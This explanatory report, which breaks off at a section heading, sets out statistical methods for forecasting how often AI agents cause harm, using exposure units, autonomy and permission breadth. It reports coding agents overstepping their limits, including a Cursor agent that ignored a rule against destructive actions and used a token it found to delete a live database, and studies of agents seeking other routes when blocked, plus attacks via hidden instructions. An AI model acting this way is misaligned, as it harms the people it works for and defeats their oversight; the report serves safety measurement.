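# Forecasting How Often AI Agents Cause Harm from Deployment Volume, Permissions and Autonomy

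## Harm counts, exposure and rates

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases. A plain chatbot only writes replies, but an agent can change things and therefore break them. Forecasting agent harm means estimating how many real losses agents will cause over a future period, given how much people use them, what their access lets them affect and how freely they act. The method comes from older fields. Road safety engineers divide crash injuries by miles driven, occupational health statisticians divide workplace injuries by hours worked, and both then model what affects the rate.

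In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine job. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent hit a credential mismatch and deleted a storage volume to fix it, despite a rule against destructive actions without explicit permission (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. According to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, the agent found an access token (in effect a password for software) on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a delete command (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Railway later recovered all the data.

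This case shows that such a deletion can happen, but very little else about the next million tasks that people hand to coding agents. To illustrate, if agents had completed 100,000 comparable tasks by then, the rate would be ten deletions per million tasks, but if they had completed a billion, it would be one per billion. Neither Crane nor Railway could have known the real total, and the case became news because it went wrong, while the uneventful tasks went unreported. Fortune (2025) had reported a similar case nine months earlier, in which an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, but that only makes two deletions over an unknown number of tasks.

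### What a rising count can mean

Longer lists of cases also leave out how much the systems were used. The Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical report, recorded 149 incidents involving AI of all kinds in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites these figures as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety work. The figures can't establish this, though it may be true. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, gives four possible explanations for a doubling of reported harms: the systems fail more often, people report more of the failures, detection has improved, or deployment has doubled.

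A simple identity shows why the count alone cannot separate them:

recorded harms = exposure × harm rate × share of harms that someone records

Exposure is the amount of activity in which a harm could occur, and the harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure. The number of recorded harms is exposure times the harm rate times the fraction of harms recorded, which depends on detection and reporting. For example, if agents perform 10 million tasks in a year and cause 20 harms per million tasks, and half of all harms are recorded, the count is 100. The next year's count is 200 if the number of tasks doubles, the rate doubles, or every harm is recorded. It is also 200 if the number of tasks quadruples while the rate halves, so recorded harms can increase even when agents become safer.

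Harm counts can rise while the rate of harm falls. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found something like this for chatbots (not agents) and self-harm in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Matching entries in one public incident database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. They estimated that conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. But conversations in which people sought support related to self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the estimated rate fell from roughly 60% to 33%.

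The fall in the rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying exposure by a failure share derived from OpenAI's own figures. The decline therefore largely reflects the improvement OpenAI reported. With rough error margins added, use grew and the rate fell in 59% of their simulated outcomes, the rate rose in 10%, and the rest fitted no category. Still, anyone with only the database entries would have seen a sixfold increase and probably drawn the opposite conclusion. For AI more broadly, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that usage is rising substantially faster than incidents, though its incident index also counts near misses and thwarted misuse.

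### Harm, misbehaviour and incident

These counts combine harms, misbehaviour and incidents. A *harm* is a loss that a person or organisation suffers, such as deleted data, lost money or injury. *Misbehaviour* is an act by the agent that breaks its instructions or rules, whether or not it causes harm. An *incident* is an event that someone recorded as a harm or a near miss.

All three occurred together at PocketOS. The agent broke a rule, the company and its customers lost 30 hours of service, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the event as an incident dated 24 April 2026. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted immediately. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since added the same delay to the interface. If the delay had been there in April, the same act by the same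 agent might have caused only a few minutes of annoyance, and quite possibly nobody would have recorded it. The harm count would then have been one lower, with no change in the misbehaviour rate.

Harm can also occur without misbehaviour. An agent that follows a badly written instruction to email every customer breaks no rule, but it may still harm those customers. A laboratory test of how often agents break rules therefore does not measure how often they cause loss. Using the test to estimate losses requires an estimate of how often a broken rule leads to a loss where the agent is deployed.

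Record-keepers disagree about whether to count near misses as incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs a public monitor of AI incidents, reserves "incident" for events that led to harm and uses "hazard" for those that plausibly could. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that other sources include near misses. The PocketOS deletion counts as an incident under either rule. The OECD monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), classes it as realised harm and includes the loss of reservations and customer records. Railway recovered that data, which shows that entries written in the first days of an event can overstate the final loss.

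A harm rate needs a counting rule for its numerator as well as its denominator, because one recorded incident can include many harms. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) follows the AI Incident Database in counting a harmful event or continuous episode, with any later lawsuits, as a single incident. By that rule PocketOS is one incident, although every car rental business that lost access to its bookings also suffered a loss. Mengesha and colleagues found database entries that each covered hundreds of instances of a harm.

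### Choosing a unit of exposure

Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Miles driven are a decent measure of exposure for a car. An agent's exposure could be measured in at least five units: users, sessions (continuous conversations with the agent), tasks (pieces of work that a person hands over), tool calls (actions that the agent takes through a tool, such as editing a file) and hours of running.

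The table below divides ten harms in one month by each unit. The totals are illustrative, but the ratio of 38 tool calls per session comes from *Agents for Everyone* (2026), which counted 5,816 calls in 153 session files from a workshop for data curators.

| Unit | Illustrative exposure in the month | Ten harms, as a rate | Per million units |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
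| Hour of running | 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 200 |
| Session | 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 |
| Task | 400,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 25 |
| Tool call | 7,600,000 | 1 in 760,000 | 1.3 |

The agents are the same in every row, yet the rates span a factor of 760. A company that wants to look safe will quote the bottom row. A larger problem is that the choice of unit can change the direction of a trend. Suppose that a year later people still hand over 400,000 tasks a month, but the tasks are longer and take three times as many tool calls, and the harms double to twenty. The rate per task has doubled, while the rate per tool call has fallen by a third. A customer deciding whether to delegate a job should look at the rate per task, and an engineer asking whether the model makes fewer mistakes per action should look at the rate per tool call.

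Each unit of exposure has a flaw. Users differ enormously in how much they use an agent. Hours are a poor measure of the opportunity for harm because the work done in an hour depends on the speed of the hardware and the model, and an agent can destroy a database in nine seconds. How much work a session contains depends on people's habits. *Codified Context* (2026) describes one coding project with 283 sessions, 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 autonomous agent turns, or about 58 turns per session. Counting each prompt as a task, rather than each session, would make that project's rate of harm per task about ten times lower. Tool calls are the easiest to count by machine, but they differ greatly in danger. In the curators' workshop, 13% of calls only read files, while 47% ran terminal commands, which can do anything from listing a folder to erasing it.

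The task is probably the best main unit of exposure because it is what people decide to delegate, provided the number of tool calls per task is also reported. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) takes a similar approach, drawn from epidemiology. Its cohort design follows individual agents as a medical study follows patients, measuring each agent's working life in completed tasks and using the commands within a task as a finer scale.

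The denominator also depends on which systems count as agents, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. OpenAI's covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires the language model to direct its own process and use of tools. A fixed script that calls a model at one step might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Counting millions of runs of such scripts would lower the harm rate even if no agent had improved.

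### Autonomy and permission breadth

Even with a good unit of exposure, some tasks are more dangerous than others. The danger probably depends heavily on two properties of the deployment, autonomy and permission breadth. *Autonomy* is how far an agent acts without a person approving or watching each step. *Permission breadth* is the range of systems the agent can affect and actions it can take with the access it has.

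The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) offers a four-level scale of autonomy adapted from aviation. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| OECD level of action autonomy | Definition | A coding assistant at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Human support (none) | The system cannot act on its output; a person uses or disregards it | Suggests a delete command, which the developer types |
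| Human-in-the-loop (low) | The system acts if a person agrees | Shows the command and waits for approval |
| Human-on-the-loop (medium) | The system acts unless a person vetoes | Runs commands while the developer watches and can interrupt |
| Human-out-of-the-loop (high) | The system acts without human involvement | Works overnight with nobody watching |

An AI agent, as defined here, takes actions itself, so its autonomy begins at the second level. Allmendinger and colleagues turned the scale into rules for coding incidents, which assign the level to the harmful act rather than the product. The coder asks who stood between the act and the people it harmed. The person harmed never counts as the human in the loop, and an organisation counts only if somebody reviews each case. The PocketOS deletion looks like human-out-of-the-loop under these rules, because nobody approved it, according to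 published accounts, and nine seconds left little time for a veto. The same agent may well ask permission for some actions and not for others within a single task, so anyone building a careful denominator would record the level for each tool call.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, meaning how well it can do the work. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from access to tools, which it calls agency. In its example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has high autonomy and, in this report's terms, almost no permission breadth. An agent with many tools that repeatedly stops for feedback has broad permissions but low autonomy.

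Railway's access tokens vary in permission breadth. The broadest kind opens everything in an account, while narrower kinds open a single workspace, a single project, or one environment within a project, such as a test copy. A separate route gives outside applications only the permissions that a user has expressly granted. The token in the PocketOS case had account-wide scope, which Abdelwahab blames partly on Railway's process for creating tokens, because it didn't make the right choice obvious. Nobody had given the agent that token for the job; the agent found it on disk. An agent's real permission breadth therefore includes every credential it can find, so a survey of the permissions that companies think they have granted would underestimate it.

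### Santoro's denominator argument

Santoro, a management professor who advises a project on classifying AI incidents, calls the missing denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. For automated vehicles, regulators can compare crashes and injuries with miles driven, vehicles in operation or hours of automated driving. Santoro argues that almost every other use of AI lacks such a measure of exposure. Nearly all large American employers use software to screen job applicants, for instance, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes.

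Medicine is Santoro's hardest case, because hospitals track adverse events carefully but still cannot turn them into rates for AI. The denominator could be every output a model generates, but a single hospital stay can trigger hundreds, most of them in the background, and hospitals cannot tell from present records which one contributed to an injury. It could be clinical decisions in which a doctor responded to an AI recommendation, which better logging would make countable. It could also be patient encounters in which any AI was active, which are easy to approximate, but this gives a trivial use the same weight as a decisive one. Each choice produces a different rate from the same harms and, Santoro adds, implies a different view of who is responsible. Even an accurate rate would not show that the AI caused the bad outcomes, since that requires a comparison with care given without it.

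This contrast slightly oversimplifies the vehicle side. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the American federal crash reports for automated vehicles do not adjust for exposure, and that several reports may describe one crash. Dividing by miles is not enough to make the rates comparable, because the same driver will have different rates on easy and hard roads. The medical side is more accurate, and agents resemble it because tool calls, tasks and sessions nest inside one another much as outputs, decisions and encounters do.

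Unlike hospital AI, agents already leave a machine-readable record of much of their activity. The count of 5,816 tool calls in the curators' workshop came from parsing session logs that the coding agent wrote as it ran. The denominator for agents is therefore largely countable, but the companies that run them hold most of the logs. Lin and colleagues describe the same situation in automated driving, where the operator has the fullest exposure data and also an interest in the result.

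## A model of expected harm from volume, permissions and autonomy

To forecast harm, an analyst multiplies the exposure expected next month or next year by an estimated harm rate. A single rate for all agents would mislead, because a coding agent that works overnight and an assistant that asks before sending each email are not equally dangerous. The analyst therefore divides use into classes with roughly uniform rates and adds up the results:

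expected harms = (tasks in class 1 × rate in class 1) + (tasks in class 2 × rate in class 2) + …

Suppose people give agents a million tasks with a rate of two harms per million, and another 100,000 tasks with a rate of 50 harms per million. The expected number of harms is 2 + 5 = 7, and most of them come from the smaller group of tasks.

### The Poisson distribution

Seven is an average over many imagined repeats of the same period, and actual counts scatter around it. If there are very many opportunities for harm, each with a tiny probability, and one harm makes another neither more nor less likely, the counts follow a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k harms is

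P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. With λ = 7, about 98% of periods have between 2 and 13 harms, so a rise from 5 to 10 may be nothing but chance.

The formula also shows that a record without harm is limited evidence of a low rate of harm. The probability of no harm is e^(−λ), which is about 5% when λ is 3. An operator whose agents have completed 100,000 tasks without harm can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 30 per million tasks.

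### Regression with exposure as an offset

To find out why rates differ between deployments, analysts use regression. The standard model predicts the logarithm of the expected count:

log(expected harms) = log(exposure) + b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x describes a feature of the deployment, such as whether a person approves every action, and the analyst estimates each b from data. The term log(exposure) is an *offset*, which means the analyst fixes its coefficient at one. Doubling exposure therefore doubles expected harms if nothing else changes, and the remaining terms sum to the logarithm of the rate of harm per unit of exposure. Effects multiply, so if x₁ is 1 for unattended tasks and 0 for others, and b₁ is 1.6, unattended tasks have e^1.6, or about five, times the rate of otherwise identical tasks.

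*Exposure-Normalized Bed and Chair Fall Rates via Continuous AI Monitoring* (2026) compares falls from beds and chairs in this way, with hours of exposure as the offset. Its analysis uses a Poisson model, or a negative binomial model if the counts vary more than 1.5 times as much as a Poisson model allows. In a negative binomial model, the variance can grow with the square of the mean, so it is the usual choice for overdispersed counts, including road crashes.

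A larger example comes from aviation. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (Kolomiiets, 2026) modelled 27,079 runway incursions at 565 American airports over 17 years, with the logarithm of each airport's traffic as the offset. An incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway's protected area. The national rate was 29.4 per million operations. The counts varied 8.6 times as much as a Poisson model allows, and even after adjustment for exposure, an airport one standard deviation above the mean had 2.84 times the national rate. Companies that run agents probably differ at least as much as airports do, so dividing by exposure will leave much of the variation between them unexplained.

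Fixing the coefficient at one assumes that harms grow in proportion to use. They might grow faster if agents start to interfere with one another, or more slowly if operators learn from experience. Kolomiiets also sets out a version that estimates the coefficient, which is a sensible check wherever there are enough data.

The exposure figure can be wrong too. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted models of this kind to AI incidents reported in the media. They measured exposure for automated vehicles in miles driven. Nobody counts how many deepfakes are produced, so they used a proxy based on the stars users had given to eight popular code projects, with each star's weight halving every 24 months. The offset carries any error in the proxy into the rate. If the proxy doubles relative to real use, the estimated rate halves even though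 nothing has become safer. Estimates of agent use based on downloads or paid accounts will have the same problem.

### Four components of the rate

Regression can show that unattended tasks are more dangerous, but forecasting the effect of a new permission or a longer task is easier with the rate split into its causes. For one class of use:

harms per task ≈ T × h × a × u

- T is the number of steps in the task, which for an agent usually means tool calls.
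- h is the hazard per step, the probability that a step goes harmfully wrong given that no earlier step did. "Harmfully wrong" here means wrong in a way that causes a loss if the agent's access allows it and nobody intervenes.
- a is the share of steps whose permissions allow the harm.
- u is the probability that nobody, whether a person or a piece of safety software, stops the error in time.

Autonomy affects the rate through T and u, since an agent with more freedom typically takes more steps between checks and has fewer people watching. Broader permissions affect it through a. In the PocketOS deletion, the account-wide token let the agent reach the live database, and the interface deleted data immediately, leaving almost no chance to stop the deletion.

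Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the four components fit directly into the regression. If log(T) is one of the x's and its estimated coefficient is close to one, harm grows roughly in proportion to task length.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) makes a similar split for misbehaviour, multiplying the probability that an agent attempts something outside its approved scope by the probability that the environment lets the attempt succeed. In one study it reviews, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%, so the environment blocked about half.

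Bouke warns against treating the two factors as separate causes, because what an agent attempts depends on what it can reach and on what has already failed. Halving permissions therefore may not halve harm. A blocked agent may give up, but it may also look for another route, as the PocketOS agent did, in which case *a* falls while *h* rises.

### The probability of harm over a task of T steps

The product T × h is an approximation. Leave permissions and intervention aside for a moment, and suppose that every step has the same hazard h. The first step goes well with probability 1 − h. If it does, the second also goes well with probability 1 − h, and so on, so all T steps go well with probability (1 − h)^T. The probability that the task goes harmfully wrong somewhere is therefore

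1 − (1 − h)^T

The derivation requires a constant hazard but not independent steps, because h is already conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. The table uses an illustrative hazard of 1% per step, far higher than a usable agent should have, so that the curve is easy to see.

| Steps | T × h | 1 − (1 − h)^T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% |
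| 200 | 200% | 86.6% |
| 400 | 400% | 98.2% |

The straight-line approximation is nearly right at ten steps. As the number of steps grows, the probability levels off because it cannot exceed 1. With a hazard of one in a million, even a task of 1,000 steps stays on the straight part of the curve.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses the same formula but incorrectly states that, at small h, doubling the number of steps T raises the probability of harm "super-linearly", meaning that the probability more than doubles. Doubling T multiplies the probability by 1 + (1 − h)^T, which is always less than two. The paper's simulation has 12 steps and a normal hazard of 0.4% for financial harm, which gives a probability of 4.7%. With 24 steps, the probability is 9.2%, or 1.95 times as high. With the 18% hazard assumed during an attack, doubling the steps raises the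 probability from 91% to 99%.

Harm could still grow faster than task length if the hazard rose during the task, perhaps because early mistakes confuse later steps. If the hazard were proportional to the step number, doubling the length of a short task would roughly quadruple the probability of harm. The formula doesn't imply that the hazard rises, and only controlled tests of agents over different task lengths can settle whether it does.

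The levelling-off also depends on what the analyst counts. The formula gives the share of tasks with at least one harm. If an agent carries on after the first harm and can cause more, the expected number of harms is T × h for tasks of any length, so it never levels off.

Real tasks also end for other reasons, because the agent finishes or gives up. Bouke includes these endings. Let e be the probability that a given attempt takes effect outside the approved scope, and q the probability that the attempt ends the run in any way. The chance of such an escape within K attempts is then

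(e / q) × [1 − (1 − q)^K]

If each attempt has a 1% chance of escape and a 1% chance of legitimate completion, the chance of an escape is about 9% within ten attempts and never exceeds 50%, however many attempts the agent makes. If the task is impossible and the agent never gives up, the chance approaches 100%. An agent that reliably stops and reports that a task is impossible therefore lowers the risk, even if each attempt is no safer.

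### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Agents complete 10 million tasks a week, and every step has a hazard of one in a million. In 80% of tasks, a person supervises the agent; these tasks take 20 steps, and supervisors catch 90% of errors. The other 20% run autonomously for 200 steps, and automatic checks and late human review catch 50% of errors. For simplicity, the example assumes that permissions allow the harm at every step, so a = 1.

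| | Supervised | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per week | 8 million | 2 million |
| Steps per task | 20 | 200 |
| Hazard per step | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Probability that nobody stops the error | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected harms per week | 16 | 200 |

The total is 216 harms a week. (The exact formula gives 199.98 for the autonomous figure instead of 200.) An autonomous task is 50 times as dangerous as a supervised one. Its greater length accounts for a factor of ten, and the higher share of errors that go uncaught accounts for a factor of five.

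If the autonomous share rises to 40% while the number of tasks stays at 10 million, supervised tasks produce 12 harms and autonomous ones 400, for a total of 412. Harms nearly double even though the model's reliability hasn't changed. A forecast based only on the number of tasks would still be 216. One based on tool calls, which rise from 560 million to 920 million, would be closer but still too low, at 355.

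Averaging across the classes also causes a large error. In the original mix, the average task has 56 steps and the average probability that nobody stops an error is 0.18. Multiplying these averages gives 101 harms, less than half the correct total, because the long tasks are also the poorly supervised ones. Forecasters can avoid this error by calculating harm separately for each class, with classes narrow enough that length, permissions and supervision don't vary together within them.

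In this example, better safeguards on autonomous tasks prevent far more harm than better safeguards on supervised tasks. With a 40% autonomous share, raising the catch rate on supervised tasks from 90% to 95% prevents six harms a week, while raising it on autonomous tasks from 50% to 75% prevents 200. Restricting permissions so that only half of the steps in autonomous tasks could do harm also prevents 200, if the agents do not respond by finding other routes.

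Most of the uncertainty in this forecast comes from the hazard estimate. If the mean is 216, a Poisson count will usually fall between about 187 and 245 by chance alone. But if the hazard is known only to within a factor of ten either way, as is realistic for agents today, the forecast ranges from about 22 to 2,160.

### Published models

Several recent papers multiply similar components, but they include autonomy and permissions in different ones. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) calculates the expected loss per decision as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, times the average size of the loss. In its invented example, a lender makes 1,000 credit decisions a month, and 3% involve a failure. If 85% of failures take effect without anyone intervening, the lender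 has 25.5 harmful decisions a month. If reviewers catch all but 15% of failures, the number falls to 4.5.

This separates the quality of the model from the quality of the oversight, which is useful because different people usually control them. But the formula assumes that failures are equally common at every level of automation. Srivastava and Sah say this may not hold, for example if highly automated systems get more testing. For agents, a more basic problem is that autonomous tasks tend to be longer and so contain more chances to fail. In the worked example, assuming equal failure rates per task would account for the fivefold effect of weaker oversight but not the tenfold effect of length. It is more plausible to assume equal failure rates per step.

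Srivastava and Sah also apply their formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 0.9 probability that a failure does harm. Treating the actual loss as the expected loss, they infer that the software release had a 98% probability of failure. This inference is invalid because an expected loss is an average over many releases, including those that caused no loss, and can't be calculated from one disastrous release.

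Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, adapt the formula that banks use for loans, in which expected loss is the probability of default times the fraction of the loan lost times the amount owed. For an agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", the number of records, accounts or dollars the agent can reach. Severity falls if the operator can detect and reverse the damage. In this formula, permissions determine the size of a harm, whereas the share a determines whether a harm is possible. Permissions can have both effects, since a token limited to a test copy would have prevented the PocketOS outage, while one limited to a single customer's data would have made it smaller.

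Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, also use a separate term for permissions. They multiply the probability of failure by exposure, the agent's authority to act and how far the failure spreads.

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for ranking the agents inside a financial institution:

score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

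Impact is scored from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5, where 5 means that nobody reviews individual actions. Each tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5 to the tool score, and each tool that can make irreversible changes adds 5, up to a cap of 20. An agent that executes trades scores 35.2, and one that looks up reference data scores 5.0. The score is an index, so a score seven times as high does not mean seven times as many harms, and multiplying it by a number of tasks would be meaningless. The score can help a bank decide which agents to examine first. It could also be used as a predictor in a regression, whose estimated coefficient would convert it into a rate ratio.

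| Model | Volume | Permissions | Autonomy | Basis for the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and Sah | Number of decisions | No separate term | Share of failures that take effect | Invented example and one trading loss |
| Nagaraj and Lee | Number of sessions | Blast radius | Steps before human review | Simulation with illustrative values |
| Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj | None | Tool score | Scale from 1 to 5 | Simulated inventory of 17 agents |
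| Bouke | Attempts and agents | Probability that the environment allows the act | Limit on attempts, chance of stopping | Published totals, reinterpreted |

Nobody has fitted any of these four models to a set of agent harms with known exposure. Bouke comes closest, but found that none of 102 published agent evaluations reported everything needed to estimate the full model. The regressions for runways and automated vehicles use real counts and exposure, so the regression method is much better established than any numbers anyone could currently put into it for agents.

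### Shared failures

The Poisson model assumes that one harm doesn't make another more likely. Agents break this assumption badly, because millions of them may run on the same underlying AI model. If an update makes that AI model more likely to run delete commands it shouldn't, every deployment becomes more dangerous on the same day.

Suppose, for example, that the forecast of 216 harms a week omits a 1% chance each week of a bad update that multiplies the hazard by 50 for that week. A bad week has about 10,800 harms, and the true weekly average is 322. An analyst who watches for half a year still has a 77% chance of seeing only ordinary weeks. The data would then appear to fit the Poisson model very well, and the analyst would conclude that the average is 216.

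Shared failures can make the number of harmful agents vary much more without changing the expected number. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of causing harm. The expected number of harmful agents is one, whether or not their failures are linked. If the agents fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one causes harm. If they all fail together or not at all, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 cause harm and a 99.9% chance that none do.

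Adding more agents does not average away the risk of sharing one model. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, it takes $2,245 to cover a single agent's losses in 99% of cases. It takes $153 per agent in a fleet of 256 independent agents, and $782 per agent if the fleet shares one model. The dollar amounts are illustrative, but Nagaraj and Lee also prove that when agents share a model, the average loss per agent in the worst outcomes stays above the expected loss, however large the fleet becomes.

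A negative binomial model only partly solves this problem, because it allows for extra variation but ordinarily treats each deployment's variation as independent. To account for shared failures, the regression needs a shared term, such as an effect for each week and each model version. Kolomiiets's model includes an effect for each year that applies to all airports. If no bad update has happened yet, the analyst cannot estimate the size of its effect from the data and has to add it as an explicit scenario with a guessed probability.

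### Rates that change

A harm rate measured in spring may not hold in autumn, because developers replace models, users hand over harder work, and operators tighten or loosen permissions. Nagaraj and Lee recommend validating the agent again whenever the underlying model changes. For forecasting, this means estimating a separate rate for each version, drawing cautiously on data from earlier versions, and giving a new version a wider range than one with months of use. Changes in the mix of tasks are easier to handle. If the analyst has defined the classes well, the rate for each class can stay fixed while its weight changes, as happened when the autonomous share doubled.

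### Adversaries

Some harms happen because someone deliberately makes the agent fail, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page it will read. Attackers react to defences, so a low rate last year may only mean that nobody had yet found an attack that worked. They also react to volume. Nagaraj and Lee point out that the reward for breaking a shared model grows with the number of agents running on it, while the effort needed to find the weakness may stay the same. Harms from attacks could then grow faster than use, which the fixed offset rules out.

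An attack also makes several components worse at once. Nagaraj and Lee simulate attacks that raise the hazard, hide the damage from reviewers and widen the agent's reach. In their simulation, attacks affect 3% of sessions but account for 98% of the worst 1%. Multiplying the components' averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, while the correct average is $1,775. This is the same error as averaging across supervised and autonomous tasks, and treating attacked sessions as a separate class likewise corrects it.

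*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models the harm from deliberate misuse of AI by multiplying the number of attempts, the probability of success and the harm per success for each type of attack, then adding up the results. In this model an attack has to pass every stage, so extra stages make success less likely, whereas an accident needs only one bad step. The paper's values are illustrative guesses, and it neglects correlation between stages. The structure still suits attacks on agents better than a historical rate does, because the analyst can vary the number of attempts and their success rate separately and report a range. Testers who try to break the agent can help estimate the success rate. Nagaraj and Lee's simulations suggest that testers should look beyond severe single weaknesses, since a moderate push on every component at once exceeded all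 the safety limits in the model.

### Rare, severe losses

In a forecast of 216 harms, a deleted test file and a ruined company each count as one. If 215 of those harms cost $1,000 each and one costs $10 million, that one accounts for 98% of the total cost. Such a distribution is heavy-tailed, and its average is very hard to estimate from a short record because most short records don't include any of the rare, very large losses.

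Frequency also doesn't reliably indicate severity. Kolomiiets found a rank correlation of −0.08 between how often an airport had runway incursions and how severe they were. Of 1,679 incursions in the 2024 fiscal year, nine fell in the two most serious categories. Ranking airports by frequency would be nearly useless for finding the next near-collision, and ranking agents by harm count could be just as uninformative about severe harm.

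The standard remedy is to model frequency and severity separately and then combine them by simulation, as banks do for operational losses such as fraud and system failures. Frequency can be a Poisson or negative binomial count, and severity should come from a heavy-tailed distribution. The result should include extreme outcomes as well as the average, and the choice of measure for the extremes matters. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation without safeguards, 99% of sessions lose less than about $17,000, but the average loss in the worst 1% is about $166,000.

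Nagaraj and Lee argue that operators should completely remove permissions that let an agent cause irreversible losses. In their simulation, human review still leaves a 0.066% chance of an irreversible catastrophe per session, which would mean about 660 catastrophes a year at a million sessions a year. Their proof that only prevention can work assumes that reviewers never stop an irreversible action in time, and they acknowledge that the conclusion weakens if reviewers sometimes do. But even if review were 100 times better, there would still be six or seven catastrophes a year at that volume.

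## How road crashes are predicted from traffic

For decades, road engineers have fitted count models with an exposure term to real crash data. They can do this because authorities in countries such as the United States and Britain record almost every road death and estimate how far people drive.

### Deaths per mile driven

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, keeps a census of fatal crashes. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), a crash enters the census if it involves a motor vehicle on a public road and somebody dies within 30 days. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) supplies the number of vehicle miles travelled, which is the denominator of the fatality rate.

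Mileage figures are estimates from samples, because nobody reads every vehicle's odometer. According to *Contextualising Safety in Numbers* (Aldred, Goel and colleagues, 2017), Britain's transport department combines about 8,000 roadside counts, each made by hand over 12 hours, with continuous data from about 300 automatic counters and the lengths of the roads.

The latest American rate is 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, for January to June 2026. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, issued in November, gives this rate and estimates 16,750 deaths in those six months. The rate fell about 3% from 1.05 in the first half of 2025. Comparing it with the rate for all of 2025, which was 1.10, would exaggerate the improvement, because American driving is regularly deadlier per mile in the second half of the year.

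The National Safety Council, a non-profit, puts the rate for the same six months at 1.12 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. That is 10% above the regulator's figure, a gap about three times the year's improvement. Different rules about which deaths count probably explain most of the gap. So even for deaths, a trend can only be measured safely within a single source.

Deaths and the death rate can move in opposite directions, and NHTSA's quarterly figures from the pandemic contain an example of each kind.

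| Quarter | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2019 | 9,193 | 1.09 |
| April to June 2020 | 9,164 | 1.43 |
| July to September 2020 | 11,358 | 1.44 |
| July to September 2021 | 11,828 | 1.41 |

In spring 2020, US road deaths fell by 0.3% from a year earlier while deaths per mile driven rose by 31%, which implies that Americans drove about a quarter less. The death count alone would have made the quarter look ordinary. In summer 2021, deaths rose by 4.1%, but driving rose by about 6%, so the rate fell slightly.

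The rate still doesn't explain the jump in 2020. People may have driven faster on emptier roads, or more careful drivers may have stayed home, so that riskier drivers made up more of the traffic. Telling these explanations apart would take separate rates for different kinds of driver.

The equivalent rate for agents is harms per million tasks. It can be calculated in the same way, but nobody keeps a full count of agent harms. Aldred and colleagues note that British police records capture deaths well, serious injuries less well and slight injuries much less well. Most agent harms are probably like slight injuries and are often not recorded, as when someone restores a deleted file and moves on. A first harm rate for agents would be more trustworthy if it counted only losses that are hard to miss, such as an outage that customers notice, but the count would be smaller. Aldred and colleagues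 included serious injuries in their study partly because deaths alone would have given them too little statistical power.

### Safety performance functions

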